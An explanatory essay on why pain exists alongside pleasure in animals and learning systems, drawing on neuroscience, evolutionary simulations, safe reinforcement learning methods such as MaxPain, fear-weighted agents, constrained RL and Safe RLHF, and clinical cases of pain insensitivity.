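An animal spends nearly all its time away from fire, so it looks simpler to make fire painful than to make everything else pleasant. Likewise, it looks simpler to make food pleasant than to make everything else unpleasant. On this view, pain and pleasure coexist because some rare things are bad and others are good.

Hunger is an awkward case for this explanation, as Tomasik noticed. A hungry animal misses the pleasure of eating, but it also feels bad while it walks, grooms or lies down, as though evolution had made everything except eating unpleasant. Addiction can work the same way, when the drug gives little pleasure but doing anything else is miserable.

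One reply is that the body only has to detect low energy reserves and maintain the discomfort of hunger until they are replenished. It doesn't need separate penalties for walking, grooming and other activities. Eating removes the discomfort and is therefore strengthened, which Skinner called negative reinforcement.

This reply rescues hunger at a price, because the same trick works for fire.

 

An intact body is also a single condition, so an animal could feel pleasure while its skin was undamaged and lose that pleasure when it got burned. Detecting intact skin is no harder than detecting damaged skin, but the signal would stay on much longer because skin is intact nearly all the time. This difference matters only if signals use significant resources, which brings us back to Ng's argument. Targeting therefore identifies which conditions would take few resources to mark as bad, namely the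 rare ones, but it is not really a separate reason for pain.

If stronger feelings use proportionally more of an animal's resources, an animal that is hungry for most of its life should find hunger neutral and a full stomach pleasant, while an animal that seldom goes hungry should find hunger unpleasant. Testing this prediction would require locating an animal's neutral point from outside, which is hard because behaviour mostly shows which of two states an animal prefers.

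### Two channels in the brain

Neurons can't fire at a rate below zero, so a brain that used one group of them for both good and bad news would have to keep them firing at some background rate. Suppose an animal has ten moments: seven neutral, one good by 5 units and two bad by 5. With one group and a background rate of 5, the neurons fire 7 × 5 = 35 times in the neutral moments, 10 times in the good one and not at all in the bad ones, for a total of 45. With separate groups for good and bad, neurons fire only in the three moments that aren't neutral, 5 times in each, for a total of 15.

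Separate channels also widen the range of events a system can tell apart. The single channel stops firing at −5, so it responds the same way to anything worse. A channel that fires more for worse events can keep increasing its response until its neurons reach their maximum rate.

*Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (Daw, Kakade and Dayan, 2002) describes opponency, an old idea in psychology and neuroscience that fits this reasoning. One system responds to events above a baseline, another to events below it, and the two inhibit each other or push behaviour in opposite directions. Daw, Kakade and Dayan thought the brain needed something like this because of a weakness in the model by Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, in which neurons that release dopamine signal a negative error by pausing. These neurons normally fire so slowly that a pause removes only a few spikes, and in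 2002 there was no evidence that other brain areas could detect such pauses or act on them.

The lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain, supplies a stronger signal. Its neurons fire more when an expected reward fails to come and less when an unexpected one arrives, and their activity suppresses dopamine neurons. The increased firing signals a negative prediction error, which doesn't by itself explain why animals feel pain.

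Daw and colleagues proposed that serotonin, another chemical messenger, acts as dopamine's opponent. Part of their case concerns animals whose lives don't divide into separate trials. Such an animal can judge each moment against the average reward it has been getting, r̄, so that its prediction error (without discounting) becomes:

δ = r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

If the average reward is 2 per step and expected future reward doesn't change, a step with no reward gives an error of −2. The term −r̄ is negative even if every reward in the animal's life has been positive. Daw and colleagues suggest that a slow serotonin signal carries this average while quick bursts of dopamine carry the rest. Their model also offers an explanation for frustration. When a long run of rewards stops, the average takes time to fall, and until it does, each step without a reward counts as a loss. A creature that only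 ever felt different degrees of bliss might also need a signal that tracks its average reward.

They suggest that the roles reverse for harm, with a slow dopamine signal for average punishment and quick serotonin signals for unexpected punishment, though they call the serotonin part speculative. Much of the evidence that dopamine and serotonin oppose each other came from drugs that affect several systems at once. There was less evidence that dopamine inhibits serotonin than the reverse, and recordings from serotonin neurons had shown few clear responses to significant events. Later experiments have linked serotonin to patience, movement and even reward, so it doesn't seem to signal only punishment.

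The Transmitter's *Dopamine gas pedal and serotonin brake team up to accelerate learning* reports more direct evidence from an experiment on mice by Robert Malenka's group at Stanford. The mice learned faster and more reliably when the researchers increased dopamine signalling and reduced serotonin signalling at the same time in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. This supports the idea that dopamine and serotonin oppose each other, but the mice were learning about rewards, so serotonin may restrain the reward signal without signalling harm.

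Insects also use separate chemicals for reward and punishment, with the roles partly reversed. In crickets, octopamine signals rewards, such as water, and dopamine signals punishments, such as salty water. Experiments suggest a similar division in honeybees, although the evidence from fruit flies is mixed. If mammals and insects use different chemicals but both keep the two signals apart, the separation may serve a function. This is weak evidence, because the comparison involves a handful of species and the separation isn't complete in either group.

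Limits on firing rates explain why a brain might use two sets of neurons, but they don't explain why activity in one of them feels bad. Even if one set signaled only "better than usual" and the other only "worse than usual", the animal's usual state could be blissful, and a slightly worse state could still feel good.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A rabbit hears a rustle in the grass. Running away costs it a mouthful of food, and staying may cost it its life. Say that a false alarm costs 1, a missed danger costs 100, and running from a real danger costs nothing. If the probability of danger is q, running costs (1 − q) × 1 on average and staying costs q × 100. Running is better when

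100q > 1 − q, or q > 1/101

which is just under 1%. Out of 1,000 rustles with a 2% chance of danger, a rabbit that always runs has 980 false alarms and pays 980. One that never runs misses 20 dangers and pays 2,000. The cautious rabbit does better although it is wrong 98% of the time.

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke-detector principle. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast because one that never did might also miss a fire. The principle explains why a well-designed animal could be afraid far more often than it is in danger, and why a tendency to feel fear could be worth having even if much of that fear turns out to be useless.

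This principle doesn't explain why fear is negative. Suppose the rabbit gets 100 for a peaceful outcome, 99 for a false alarm and 0 for getting caught. The differences are the same as before, so the rabbit should still run whenever the probability of a predator is above 1/101. The principle also applies to opportunities. If a chance to mate is rare and valuable and an unnecessary approach does little harm, an animal should approach even on weak evidence, and hope alone may be enough to make it do so.

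Unequal stakes do help to explain pain when feelings take resources to produce. Suppose an animal has 99 uneventful days and one disaster, which must feel 100 units worse than an uneventful day. If the uneventful days feel neutral, the animal needs one pain of strength 100, whereas if the disaster feels neutral, it needs 99 pleasures of that strength. A system that economizes on feelings would therefore mark a rare and very large loss with intense suffering. By the same reasoning, it would mark a rare and very large gain with intense pleasure, so the argument gives a reason to expect more pain than pleasure only where disasters are greater than windfalls.

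### Reward functions that programs discovered

Researchers can use a computer to search for the rewards that make a simulated creature successful, and check whether any are negative. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put a learner in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved its hunger for one step. After drinking, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step, and it couldn't eat while thirsty. Its fitness, which stood in for reproductive success, was the number of steps on which it was not hungry, so drinking helped only by allowing it to eat.

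The learner itself never saw its fitness. It learned from rewards attached to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and the researchers tried 3,240 sets of rewards, with values from −1 to 1, over lives of 75,000 steps. The best set was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

So the best rewards did contain tiny penalties. Every set of rewards that beat the best reward based on fitness alone gave a hungry learner less reward when it was also thirsty. The most successful gap between these two states was 0.04, and the results were sensitive to its size. Some sets made relief from thirst so attractive that the learner stayed hydrated but did badly at getting food.

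This gap could exist without thirst scoring below zero. The negative rewards probably mattered because they encouraged exploration, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments. A reward that was positive for being fed and zero otherwise did very poorly, and Singh and colleagues presume this was because it could not encourage exploration in the same way. Adding 0.05 to all four rewards would remove every negative number. With their discount factor of 0.99, the learner would behave identically if its starting estimates also rose by 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5. Evolution could therefore, in principle, produce optimistic expectations instead of unpleasant states.

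The experiment does support a more general reason for feelings that don't mirror fitness. A learner with unlimited time and memory could work out that water matters because it makes eating possible, but a limited one does better if thirst bothers it directly. Sorg, Singh and Lewis similarly argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can improve a limited artificial agent's performance at its designer's goal, even when the rewards differ from that goal.

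Work of this kind goes back at least to 1991, when David Ackley and Michael Littman evolved simulated creatures that inherited a way of rating their situation. The creatures learned from changes in the rating, so a fall discouraged whatever they had just done. Penalties were therefore part of the design, even if the ratings always stayed positive.

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) let simulated evolution determine whether seeing a predator was rewarding or punishing. Their world held up to 450 prey and 50 predators. Each animal inherited, with mutations, weights that determined how rewarding it found eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. These weights began close to zero. Offspring didn't inherit anything their parents had learned, so each learned how to behave from scratch, guided by its inherited rewards. Animals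 that ran out of energy died, and well-fed ones were more likely to reproduce.

Here a negative weight meant that seeing a predator was worse than not seeing one, because that part of the reward was zero when no predator was in view. Such weights evolved often, and they were more strongly negative when the predators had larger mouths and could catch prey more easily. But in two of the five standard runs, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators, along with a strong positive reward for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya think that living in groups may have made individual avoidance less necessary.

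Another run supports that explanation. The prey split into two lineages about halfway through. One lineage mostly found predators rewarding and stayed in larger groups, while the other found them unpleasant, turned away from them more sharply and spent more time alone. The two coexisted for millions of steps before the fearful lineage outnumbered the other. Attraction to companions gave the first lineage much of the protection that fear gave the second.

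High stakes were not enough to produce fear either. In a version without predators, the animals could fall into fixed pits and lose 10 units of energy, which was serious because prey needed roughly 10 to 20 units to survive. They still did not evolve a fear of the pits. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that fear evolved in response to predators because predators, unlike pits, actively hunt.

Creatures in the grid world and the predator world lost nothing by having strong feelings. These worlds therefore can't be used to test Ng's explanation, and the penalties that emerged in them must have had other causes. Researchers could test the explanation directly by making each reward use up energy in proportion to its size and checking whether the neutral point moved towards the most common state.

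### What changes in software

A program usually stores each reward in a fixed number of bits, often 64, so −5 takes up as much space as 0 or 5. The premise that a stronger feeling uses more resources therefore doesn't hold for programs, and neither does any argument for putting the zero at the median or the mean. The constraint on firing rates doesn't apply either, because a single number can be positive or negative. Resource use could matter again if the rewards came from people who had to spend time on each judgement. They would then save time by commenting only on unusual results, good or bad, and letting silence count as zero.

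Unequal stakes matter as much in software as in animals, but only for the differences between rewards. If missing a danger is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, those differences have to reflect that ratio, whether or not any reward is negative. Innate fear is harder to justify in software. An animal can't learn from its own death, so it must already have any fear that prevents a fatal mistake. A program that dies in a simulation can restart with everything it learned from dying, so it needs built-in fear only where its mistakes have real consequences.

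## The case for learning about danger separately from reward

The strongest computational argument for separate signals for reward and danger starts from the fact that, for some learners, the harm they suffer while learning matters as well as how they behave in the end. A robot learning its way around a real building can fall down the stairs and break, and an animal has only one life to learn in.

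An ordinary reinforcement learner adds good and bad outcomes into one total. Suppose a fox that raids a farmyard gets food worth 12 and a dog bite worth −10, while hunting mice in a safe field earns 1. The farmyard's total is +2, which is higher than the field's, so the fox should go back every night. That is sensible if a good meal makes up for a bite. But if the third bite will be fatal, the total is misleading, because a fox that remembers only "+2" can't tell a large, dangerous meal from a small, safe one.

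The argument for separate learning is that combining rewards and harms into a single total lets later gains cancel earlier losses, even though nothing can make up for some losses, such as a crippling injury or death. A learner should therefore predict harm separately from reward and combine the two predictions only when it chooses an action.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a single total can include the loss of all the meals the fox would have eaten had it lived. If the fox knew how badly hurt it already was and could learn from thousands of lives, its estimate for a third raid would fall well below its estimate for the field. The argument supports only the narrower claim that a learner which subtracts harm from reward may take fatal risks while its estimates are still poor.

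Separate predictions also help when priorities change. A well-fed fox might value food at half the usual amount. If it remembers 12 for the food and −10 for the danger, it can immediately work out that a raid is now worth 6 − 10 = −4. If it remembers only the total of +2, it has to go back to the farmyard to find out. Mahajan (2025) similarly notes in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* that learners that keep separate values for different objectives can adapt quickly to a new situation.

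### Pain as a control signal

Seymour applies this reasoning to animals and argues that pain serves mainly to teach. When a child touches a hot stove, pulling the hand away limits the burn, but most of the benefit of pain comes from the child avoiding the stove later.

Learning from pain is difficult when the mistake comes long before it. If a child does five things in a row and the last one ends in a burn, any of the five could have been the mistake. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem. Prediction errors offer a solution because they let the learner revise its estimates at every step, without waiting for the burn. Over repeated experiences, the expectation of pain moves back to the earliest reliable warning.

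Seymour describes several layers of control that use such predictions. Innate reflexes act within a few hundred milliseconds. Pavlovian learning lets a cue that predicts pain trigger those defences in advance. In instrumental learning, the learner discovers which actions end or prevent pain. A mental model of the world allows people to plan or to learn from other people's warnings.

Brain-imaging studies of instrumental learning suggest that people learn about relief and pain in parallel. Seymour proposes that they do so because relief values can approximate the best outcome an action might have, and pain values the worst. Adding them together too early would discard information that could keep an animal safe. The separation could still be an accident of biology, since neurons can't fire at negative rates. To test whether it is useful, researchers have built it into programs, which can represent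 negative values directly.

### Best case and worst case

Q-learning, a standard method, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step the learner moves this estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the new state and the maximum is over the actions available there. The learner in effect assumes that its next action will be the best one.

Suppose a robot can reach its charger, for a reward of 10, in two moves along the top of a staircase or three along the far wall. A fall gives a reward of −20 and ends the run, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Once the robot has learned the layout, it values the edge route at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the wall route at 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The penalty for falling affects neither value, because stepping off the edge is never the best move. Ignoring the penalty would be fine if the robot always made its best move, but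 while it is still learning it makes some random moves, and one of them may take it down the stairs.

Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, proposed a method called MaxPain to put the fall back in. It splits each reward into a positive part, r⁺, and a negative part, r⁻, one of which is always zero. The learner then keeps two sets of estimates:

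Q⁺(s, a) moves towards r⁺ + γ max Q⁺(s′, a′)

Q⁻(s, a) moves towards r⁻ + γ min Q⁻(s′, a′)

The first set assumes that the best action will follow and the second that the worst will. The learner combines them only when it has to act. In a simple version it gives each action the score wQ⁺ + (1 − w)Q⁻, where the weight w lies between 0 and 1, and favours actions with higher scores. For the robot's first move, the numbers are:

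| First move | Q⁺ | Q⁻ | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the stairs | 9 | −18 | −4.5 | 6.3 |
| Towards the wall | 8.1 | −14.6 | −3.2 | 5.8 |

Even the move towards the wall has a bad worst case, because the robot could turn round, walk to the stairs and fall. But that fall would happen later, so discounting makes it count for less. The robot takes the wall route if w is below about 0.79 and the edge route if w is higher.

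MaxPain also makes the zero point important again, so the programmer has to decide which outcomes count as harm. If a programmer added 20 to every reward, r⁻ would be zero everywhere and the learner would have no harm signal to learn from. The same change would not affect which behaviour is best for an ordinary learner in an endless task.

Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and in a delayed version of the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. It improved performance in both. They reported the clearest gains early on, when the learners explored better and behaved much more safely.

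Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, isolated the effect of the worst-case rule. They calculated values for a maze on a 9 × 9 grid, with a penalty of 0.1 for hitting a wall and no other rewards or penalties. With γ at 0.9, the best-case rule gave every square a value of 0, because a careful agent can avoid the walls from anywhere. The worst-case rule gave −1 to squares beside a wall, where an agent could keep hitting it forever for a total discounted penalty of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Squares one step further away got −0.9 and the safest ones −0.81. An agent that chooses the action with the least bad worst case therefore stays well away from the walls, whereas one that uses the best-case values avoids only immediate collisions.

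When the worst-case learner had to learn these values by moving around the maze, it reached the goal quickly at first, but later found two safe squares and stayed in them for long periods. Reaching the goal earned no reward in this test, so the learner had no reason to leave. A worst-case channel can steer a learner away from danger, but the learner also needs the reward channel to direct it towards a goal.

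### Whether one channel could do the same

The robot could also account for the stairs without a second channel, by no longer assuming that it will act perfectly. If one in ten of its moves at the edge ends in a fall, the edge route is worth about 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20) = 6.3. The wall route stays close to 8.1, because random moves there mostly waste a little time. A single-channel learner that values its actual behaviour, mistakes included, therefore chooses the wall route. In a well-known example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, such a learner keeps back from a cliff, while Q-learning goes along the edge and sometimes falls.

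Wang and Uchibe's method makes it possible to compare these options. It borrows from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which encourages a learner to keep its choices varied, and replaces the best or worst case with a kind of average:

(1/η) log(average over actions of exp(ηQ))

The formula gives a value close to the best action's when η is large and positive, the plain mean at η = 0, and a value close to the worst action's when η is large and negative. If three actions are worth 0, 0 and −1, it gives −0.24 at η = 1, −0.33 at η = 0 and −0.45 at η = −1. The reward channel uses a positive η and the punishment channel a negative one, so neither has to be completely optimistic or pessimistic.

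The better a learner avoids pain, the less experience of pain it has to learn from. To address this, Wang and Uchibe sorted the learner's experiences into two stores, one for the reward channel and one for the punishment channel. An experience was more likely to go into the punishment store if a pain-seeking policy would be likely to take the same action.

The system was tested in three simulated mazes on a Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser range sensor. The robot received a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.5 for each collision. On average over five runs per method in each maze, the softer two-channel learners generally took fewer steps and had fewer collisions than a version that used the strict best and worst cases. Separate stores usually helped too, although in the three-room maze they led to shorter routes but more collisions.

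However, one of the best results for safety came from a learner with a single channel. With η = 0, it averaged over all its possible next actions and was very good at avoiding collisions in two of the three mazes. Wang and Uchibe attribute this to the mean, which makes the learner less reckless than the maximum would and less timid than the minimum would.

The comparison between one channel and two is also uneven. The single-channel learners used a discount factor of 0.9, while the two-channel learners used 0.99 for reward and 0.9 for punishment. A goal 20 steps away keeps 12% of its value at 0.9 and 82% at 0.99, and that difference alone could make a learner head for the goal more directly. Setting the two discount factors separately is an advantage of having two channels, but a fair test would also have tried 0.99 with one channel. The results depended heavily on such settings, and Wang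 and Uchibe showed results for only the best value of η in the methods where it was adjustable.

In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter compared two neural networks learning to move a robot arm, only one of which received signals of potential damage like those from an animal's pain receptors. The signals reduced the arm's errors, shortened its movements and made learning less dependent on the network's starting weights. Conventional punishment, in the form of a negative reward, could make all the relevant measures worse. So sensing danger may help a learner even when penalizing it for danger doesn't, and sensing danger requires an additional input, which is different from a second set of values.

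### A fear that fades with experience

With a fixed w, a MaxPain learner is as cautious in a familiar place as in a strange one. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* whether fear should lose influence as a learner gets to know its surroundings.

They laid a Pavlovian fear system over an ordinary Q-learner. The Q-learner learns from rewards and punishments together. The fear system learns only how much pain to expect in each state, F(s), and pushes the agent towards withdrawal whether or not withdrawal is the best choice. The score of a withdrawal action is

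(1 − ω)A(s, a) + ωF(s)

where A is the advantage that the Q-learner has estimated and ω is the weight on fear. Other actions get only the first term. In the flexible version, the agent keeps a running average of the size of its prediction errors, ignoring their sign, and ω rises and falls in proportion to it, up to a maximum of 1. An agent that keeps being surprised is therefore more fearful than one whose predictions come true.

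The main test was a grid world with a goal that gave a reward of 1 and painful squares that gave a penalty of 0.1. The agent moved in the intended direction 90% of the time and slipped to one side the other 10%. Mahajan and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 episodes, averaged the results over 10 runs, and measured the pain it accumulated and the steps it took.

As the fixed value of ω rose to 0.5, agents suffered less pain but took more steps. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both pain and steps because it was so reluctant to approach the painful squares that it struggled to find the goal, and an episode ended only when it got there. The flexible agent was nearly as safe as the one at 0.5 and took far fewer steps. Its ω fell during learning but settled at 0.42 because occasional slips kept producing surprises.

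This result supports flexibility less strongly than it appears to, because the researchers tuned the flexible agent for each grid to get the best balance of pain and steps. The main comparison included only three fixed values of ω, and only one of them, 0.5, was close to 0.42. The researchers acknowledge the tuning and claim only that some settings ease the trade-off. A further experiment gives better support. When they moved the goal to another corner halfway through the run, the flexible agent found it efficiently, while the agent with ω fixed at 0.5 was slow to adapt.

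The fearful agents also had a head start. The researchers trained their withdrawal responses in advance, in the same grid but with only the punishments present, to stand in for what evolution gives an animal. The fearful agents therefore began with information about which moves led away from pain, while the ordinary learner had to discover this. Some of the added safety presumably comes from that information, which a programmer could also give to a single-channel learner through its starting estimates.

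Another experiment used a T-shaped maze with a smaller reward on the left and a larger one on the right, behind a patch of painful squares. The right side was slightly better even after subtracting the pain and discounting for distance, and the ordinary learner went to each side about equally often. As ω increased, the agents went right less often, so they had fewer chances to learn what was there, and the value of the larger reward spread less far back along the route. Fear can therefore keep an agent from finding evidence that the fear is excessive.

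Mahajan and colleagues count this as a benefit as well as a drawback. The fear system keeps a record of pain that no reward can erase, which puts a soft limit on losses. The agent is right to avoid the painful squares if they stand for injuries that the reward function penalizes too lightly, but if the penalty is accurate, it passes up a better option. One reason for a separate channel is therefore that the reward function may be wrong.

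The researchers don't claim that the fear system is necessary, because an ordinary learner with greater sensitivity to punishment might behave in much the same way. Doubling the penalty for a bite would change the farmyard's total from 12 − 10 = +2 to 12 − 20 = −8, and the fox would hunt mice without a separate fear system. They prefer the fear system as an account of animals because its brain circuits are well known, and nobody has reliably found a circuit that simply scales punishments up.

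### Testing the model with electric shocks

To see whether people adjust their fear in this way, Mahajan and colleagues recruited 30 adults and analysed data from 28. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a series of jellyfish in four colours. They could touch a jellyfish or pull their hand back, and either response might lead to a painful shock on the hand.

One colour was safer to touch and another safer to avoid, and in both cases the right response prevented a shock 80% of the time and the wrong one only 20%. In the first 120 trials, the other two colours led to a shock half the time, whatever the participants did. In the last 120, these colours followed the same rules as the first two. If fear depends on uncertainty, people should have been more inclined to pull back in the first half.

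The participants received about 89 shocks on average. Random responses would have brought 120, and someone who knew every rule from the start would still have expected 66. So they learned the task fairly well, but the predicted fall in their tendency to withdraw was not statistically significant in direct measures of their behaviour (p = 0.76 for choices and 0.15 for reaction times).

The evidence for flexible fear comes from fitting four models to the data and comparing how well each predicted responses that it hadn't seen. A lower score means better predictions:

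| Model | Choices only | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 8,201.5 | 12,539.1 |
| With a constant preference for touching or withdrawing | 7,960.0 | 12,303.0 |
| With fixed fear as well | 7,947.8 | 12,296.4 |
| With flexible fear instead of fixed | 7,863.8 | 12,205.5 |

The constant preference, which for most people was for touching, made the biggest difference. Fixed fear added little, and making the fear flexible added considerably more.

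This supports a bias that changes during the task, but it doesn't show that uncertainty drives the change. Uncertainty could only fall from the first half to the second, so a bias that faded with practice might fit the data just as well. Mahajan and colleagues say that a stricter test would also include jellyfish that became less predictable. The task also offered no reward to weigh against the shocks, since the best outcome was that nothing happened. It therefore tested whether people have an adjustable urge to withdraw, but it doesn't show whether they track pain and reward separately.

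### Setting a limit on harm

Engineers have another way to stop rewards from cancelling harm, which is to set a limit. In constrained reinforcement learning, the learner receives a cost c as well as a reward r at each step, and looks for the policy π that will

maximise J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and d is the highest expected cost that the designer will accept. A common way to solve the problem is to introduce a multiplier, λ, which is never negative:

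max over π, min over λ ≥ 0: J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ sets how much each unit of harm counts against reward. The algorithm raises λ when the learner's expected harm is above the limit and lowers it when expected harm is below the limit.

Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, or slowly, for a reward of 7 and a cost of 1. Its average cost must not exceed 2. The robot chooses the speed with the higher value of reward minus λ times cost. When λ is below 1, it drives fast, which puts its cost over the limit, so λ rises. When λ is above 1, it drives slowly, which keeps its cost under the limit, so λ falls. The best solution is to drive fast on a third of the trips, which gives an average cost of 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 and an average reward of 8.

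For any fixed λ, this learner maximizes an ordinary reward, r − λc, which combines benefit and harm in one total. It needs a separate measure of harm to find the right λ. A single total also can't identify the right mixture of trips, because at λ = 1 fast trips, slow trips and every mixture of them score the same.

Because the limit applies only to the average, the robot in this example incurs twice the permitted cost on every fast trip, and the slow trips offset it. If a cost of 4 means a broken robot, the average is again cancelling losses that it shouldn't. A limit of zero prevents this as long as costs are never negative, but a robot allowed no risk at all might have to stay in its dock.

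Other methods focus on the worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average of the worst few per cent of results. If an action earns 2 nine times out of ten and loses 10 the tenth time, its mean is 0.8, but the average of its worst tenth is −10. A learner that maximises this measure would choose a certain 0.5 instead. It needs only one reward signal, and Mahajan and colleagues accept that it could produce similarly safe choices. They object that it solves the wrong problem correctly, because it takes only bad outcomes into account, whereas fear is an imperfect solution to the right problem. That may be true of their grid worlds, but focusing mostly on bad outcomes is not a mistake if the goal is to avoid ruin.

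### What a memory of danger adds to a limit

Mahajan's thesis follows an earlier review in dividing safe reinforcement learning into methods that change the learner's goal and methods that change how it explores. A limit on expected cost changes the goal, while a fear system changes exploration, so the two can work together. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that fear could be seen as a way to minimize constraint violations.

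The multiplier usually responds after the learner has exceeded the limit, because it rises in response to measured costs. A fear system can steer an agent away from a place as soon as it has learned to expect pain there. Fear can also be strong in an unpredictable corridor and weak in a familiar one, while the multiplier gives costs the same weight everywhere. Neither method prevents the first accident without some prior knowledge. In the grid worlds, learned fear and the estimate of uncertainty both started at zero, so the agent had no fear of squares it had never visited.

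A separate memory of danger could also help neural networks, which can forget a catastrophe because they have learned to avoid it. When a network trains on its recent experience, examples of the catastrophe become rare, its estimates drift, and it makes the same mistake again. Even on toy problems, deep Q-networks have kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as they kept learning. A separate predictor that keeps training on the old disasters could warn the learner in time, even if the program simply subtracted the predictor's output from the ordinary reward.

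However, a cost limit is easier to interpret than a weight on fear. A designer who sets d = 2 knows what average cost to expect if the method works, but one who sets ω = 0.5 can't know in advance how much pain the agent will incur. Many constrained learners also predict cost separately for each state, so they already keep a record of where danger lies. The fear models add worst-case prediction and a weight that depends on uncertainty. Neither Wang and Uchibe nor Mahajan and colleagues compared their agents with a constrained learner, so it isn't known how much safety these additions provide.

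### Separate cost models for language models

The same division appears in language model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. If people judge helpfulness and harmlessness together, a very helpful answer to a dangerous request can get a high score.

Safe RLHF, published in 2023 by a group at Peking University, uses one set of comparisons to train a reward model for helpfulness and another to train a cost model for harm. People also label each answer as safe or unsafe, and the cost model learns to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. The language model then learns to maximise reward while keeping its expected cost under a limit. A multiplier λ, adjusted during training, sets how heavily cost counts against reward. After three rounds, the share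 of harmful answers to the group's test prompts had fallen from about half to a few per cent. Adjusting λ also gave a better balance of helpfulness and safety than using a fixed weight.

Because the limit applies to the average cost, safe answers can offset unsafe ones. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero despite the one very harmful answer. Rectified Policy Optimization, a 2024 method, penalises every unsafe answer and gives no credit for answers that are safer than they need to be. In the example, the safe answers would count as 0 and the average would be +0.5, over the limit. Its developers reported that it produced safer models than limiting the average did. In 2025 researchers extended Safe RLHF to models that take images as well as text.

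These systems rely on only part of the argument for separate signals. Their designers don't want helpfulness to offset harm, and a separate cost model helps them enforce that. The other part, the need to be careful while still learning, applies to a language model only when its actions in training affect real people or real computers.

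## Whether a warning signal has to hurt

A program can use a number that represents harm without feeling anything. People who burn a hand can tell where the damage is and roughly how bad it is, but they also feel something unpleasant that is hard to ignore. Pain researchers call these the sensory and affective sides of pain. Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021), in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, point out that a designer can tie a learner's motivation directly to outcomes through its reward function, which leaves feelings with no obvious function. For example, a self-driving car whose reward function penalises danger will avoid danger, and it doesn't seem to need fear as well.

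### The argument from override

Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that pain has to be unpleasant because animals that plan would otherwise ignore it.

Gwern compares an animal to a company. Managers judge their decisions by forecasts and targets, which give quick answers but may measure the wrong thing. Bankruptcy is a slow, crude test that doesn't show which decision was at fault, but a failing company goes bankrupt however optimistic its forecasts are. An animal likewise plans quickly from guesses, and bad guesses eventually kill it. Pain works like an early, survivable version of that slow test, because it depends on the state of the body and not on what the animal believes about its plan.

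The argument has four steps:

- A planner that receives a neutral warning can find reasons to ignore it.
- Some of those reasons will be wrong, and acting on them can cripple or kill.
- The warning therefore has to count against a plan whether or not the planner thinks it should.
- In animals, painfulness is what makes it count.

Suppose a runner with a sprained ankle values finishing a race at 10. Running on will do 30 worth of damage, but because she badly wants to finish, she estimates the damage at only 4. With only a neutral warning, running on seems worth 10 − 4 = 6, so she continues. If the ankle also hurts, and the pain subtracts another 12 that she can't revise down, running on comes to 10 − 4 − 12 = −6 and she stops. If she were escaping from a fire, and escape were worth 100, she would run despite the pain, which would be the right choice because escape is worth more than the damage.

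The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella imagined a nervous system without this kind of conflict, in which running across hot desert sand to reach water would feel good because it was the right thing to do. Gwern asks what happens if the sand is hotter than expected or there is no water. The creature would feel nothing to discourage it from running, so it might keep enjoying the run until it had badly damaged its feet.

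Gwern writes that people must not be able to override pain, but also that they override it all the time, when they go to the gym, accept a needle or, in an extreme case, saw off a trapped hand. The two claims are compatible if "override" has two meanings. People can act despite pain, but they can't switch it off by deciding that it is mistaken. The pain still counts against the plan, and if the reward they hoped for never arrives, they eventually change their minds.

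Gwern doesn't think that every mind needs warning signals that hurt. An amoeba has no real choices to make, and a superintelligent machine might plan each movement so well that it never needed correcting. The argument applies to planners between these extremes, which can think of reasons to ignore a warning, including sometimes bad ones.

### People who feel no pain, or do not mind it

Doctors have described people who lack one side of pain, or both:

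| Case | Information about damage | Unpleasantness |
|---|---|---|
| Leprosy and congenital insensitivity | Missing | Missing |
| Jo Cameron and the Marsili family | Reduced | Reduced or brief |
| Pain asymbolia | Present | Missing |
| Morphine taken after pain has begun | Present | Missing or much reduced |
| One stroke patient | Mostly missing | Present |

Paul Brand, a surgeon in Vellore in southern India, wanted to know why people with leprosy lost their fingers and toes. According to CMC Vellore's *Dr Paul Brand* (2023), he concluded that painlessness was the most destructive aspect of the disease. Leprosy had numbed parts of his patients' bodies, so they were injuring themselves without noticing. People born unable to feel pain face similar dangers.

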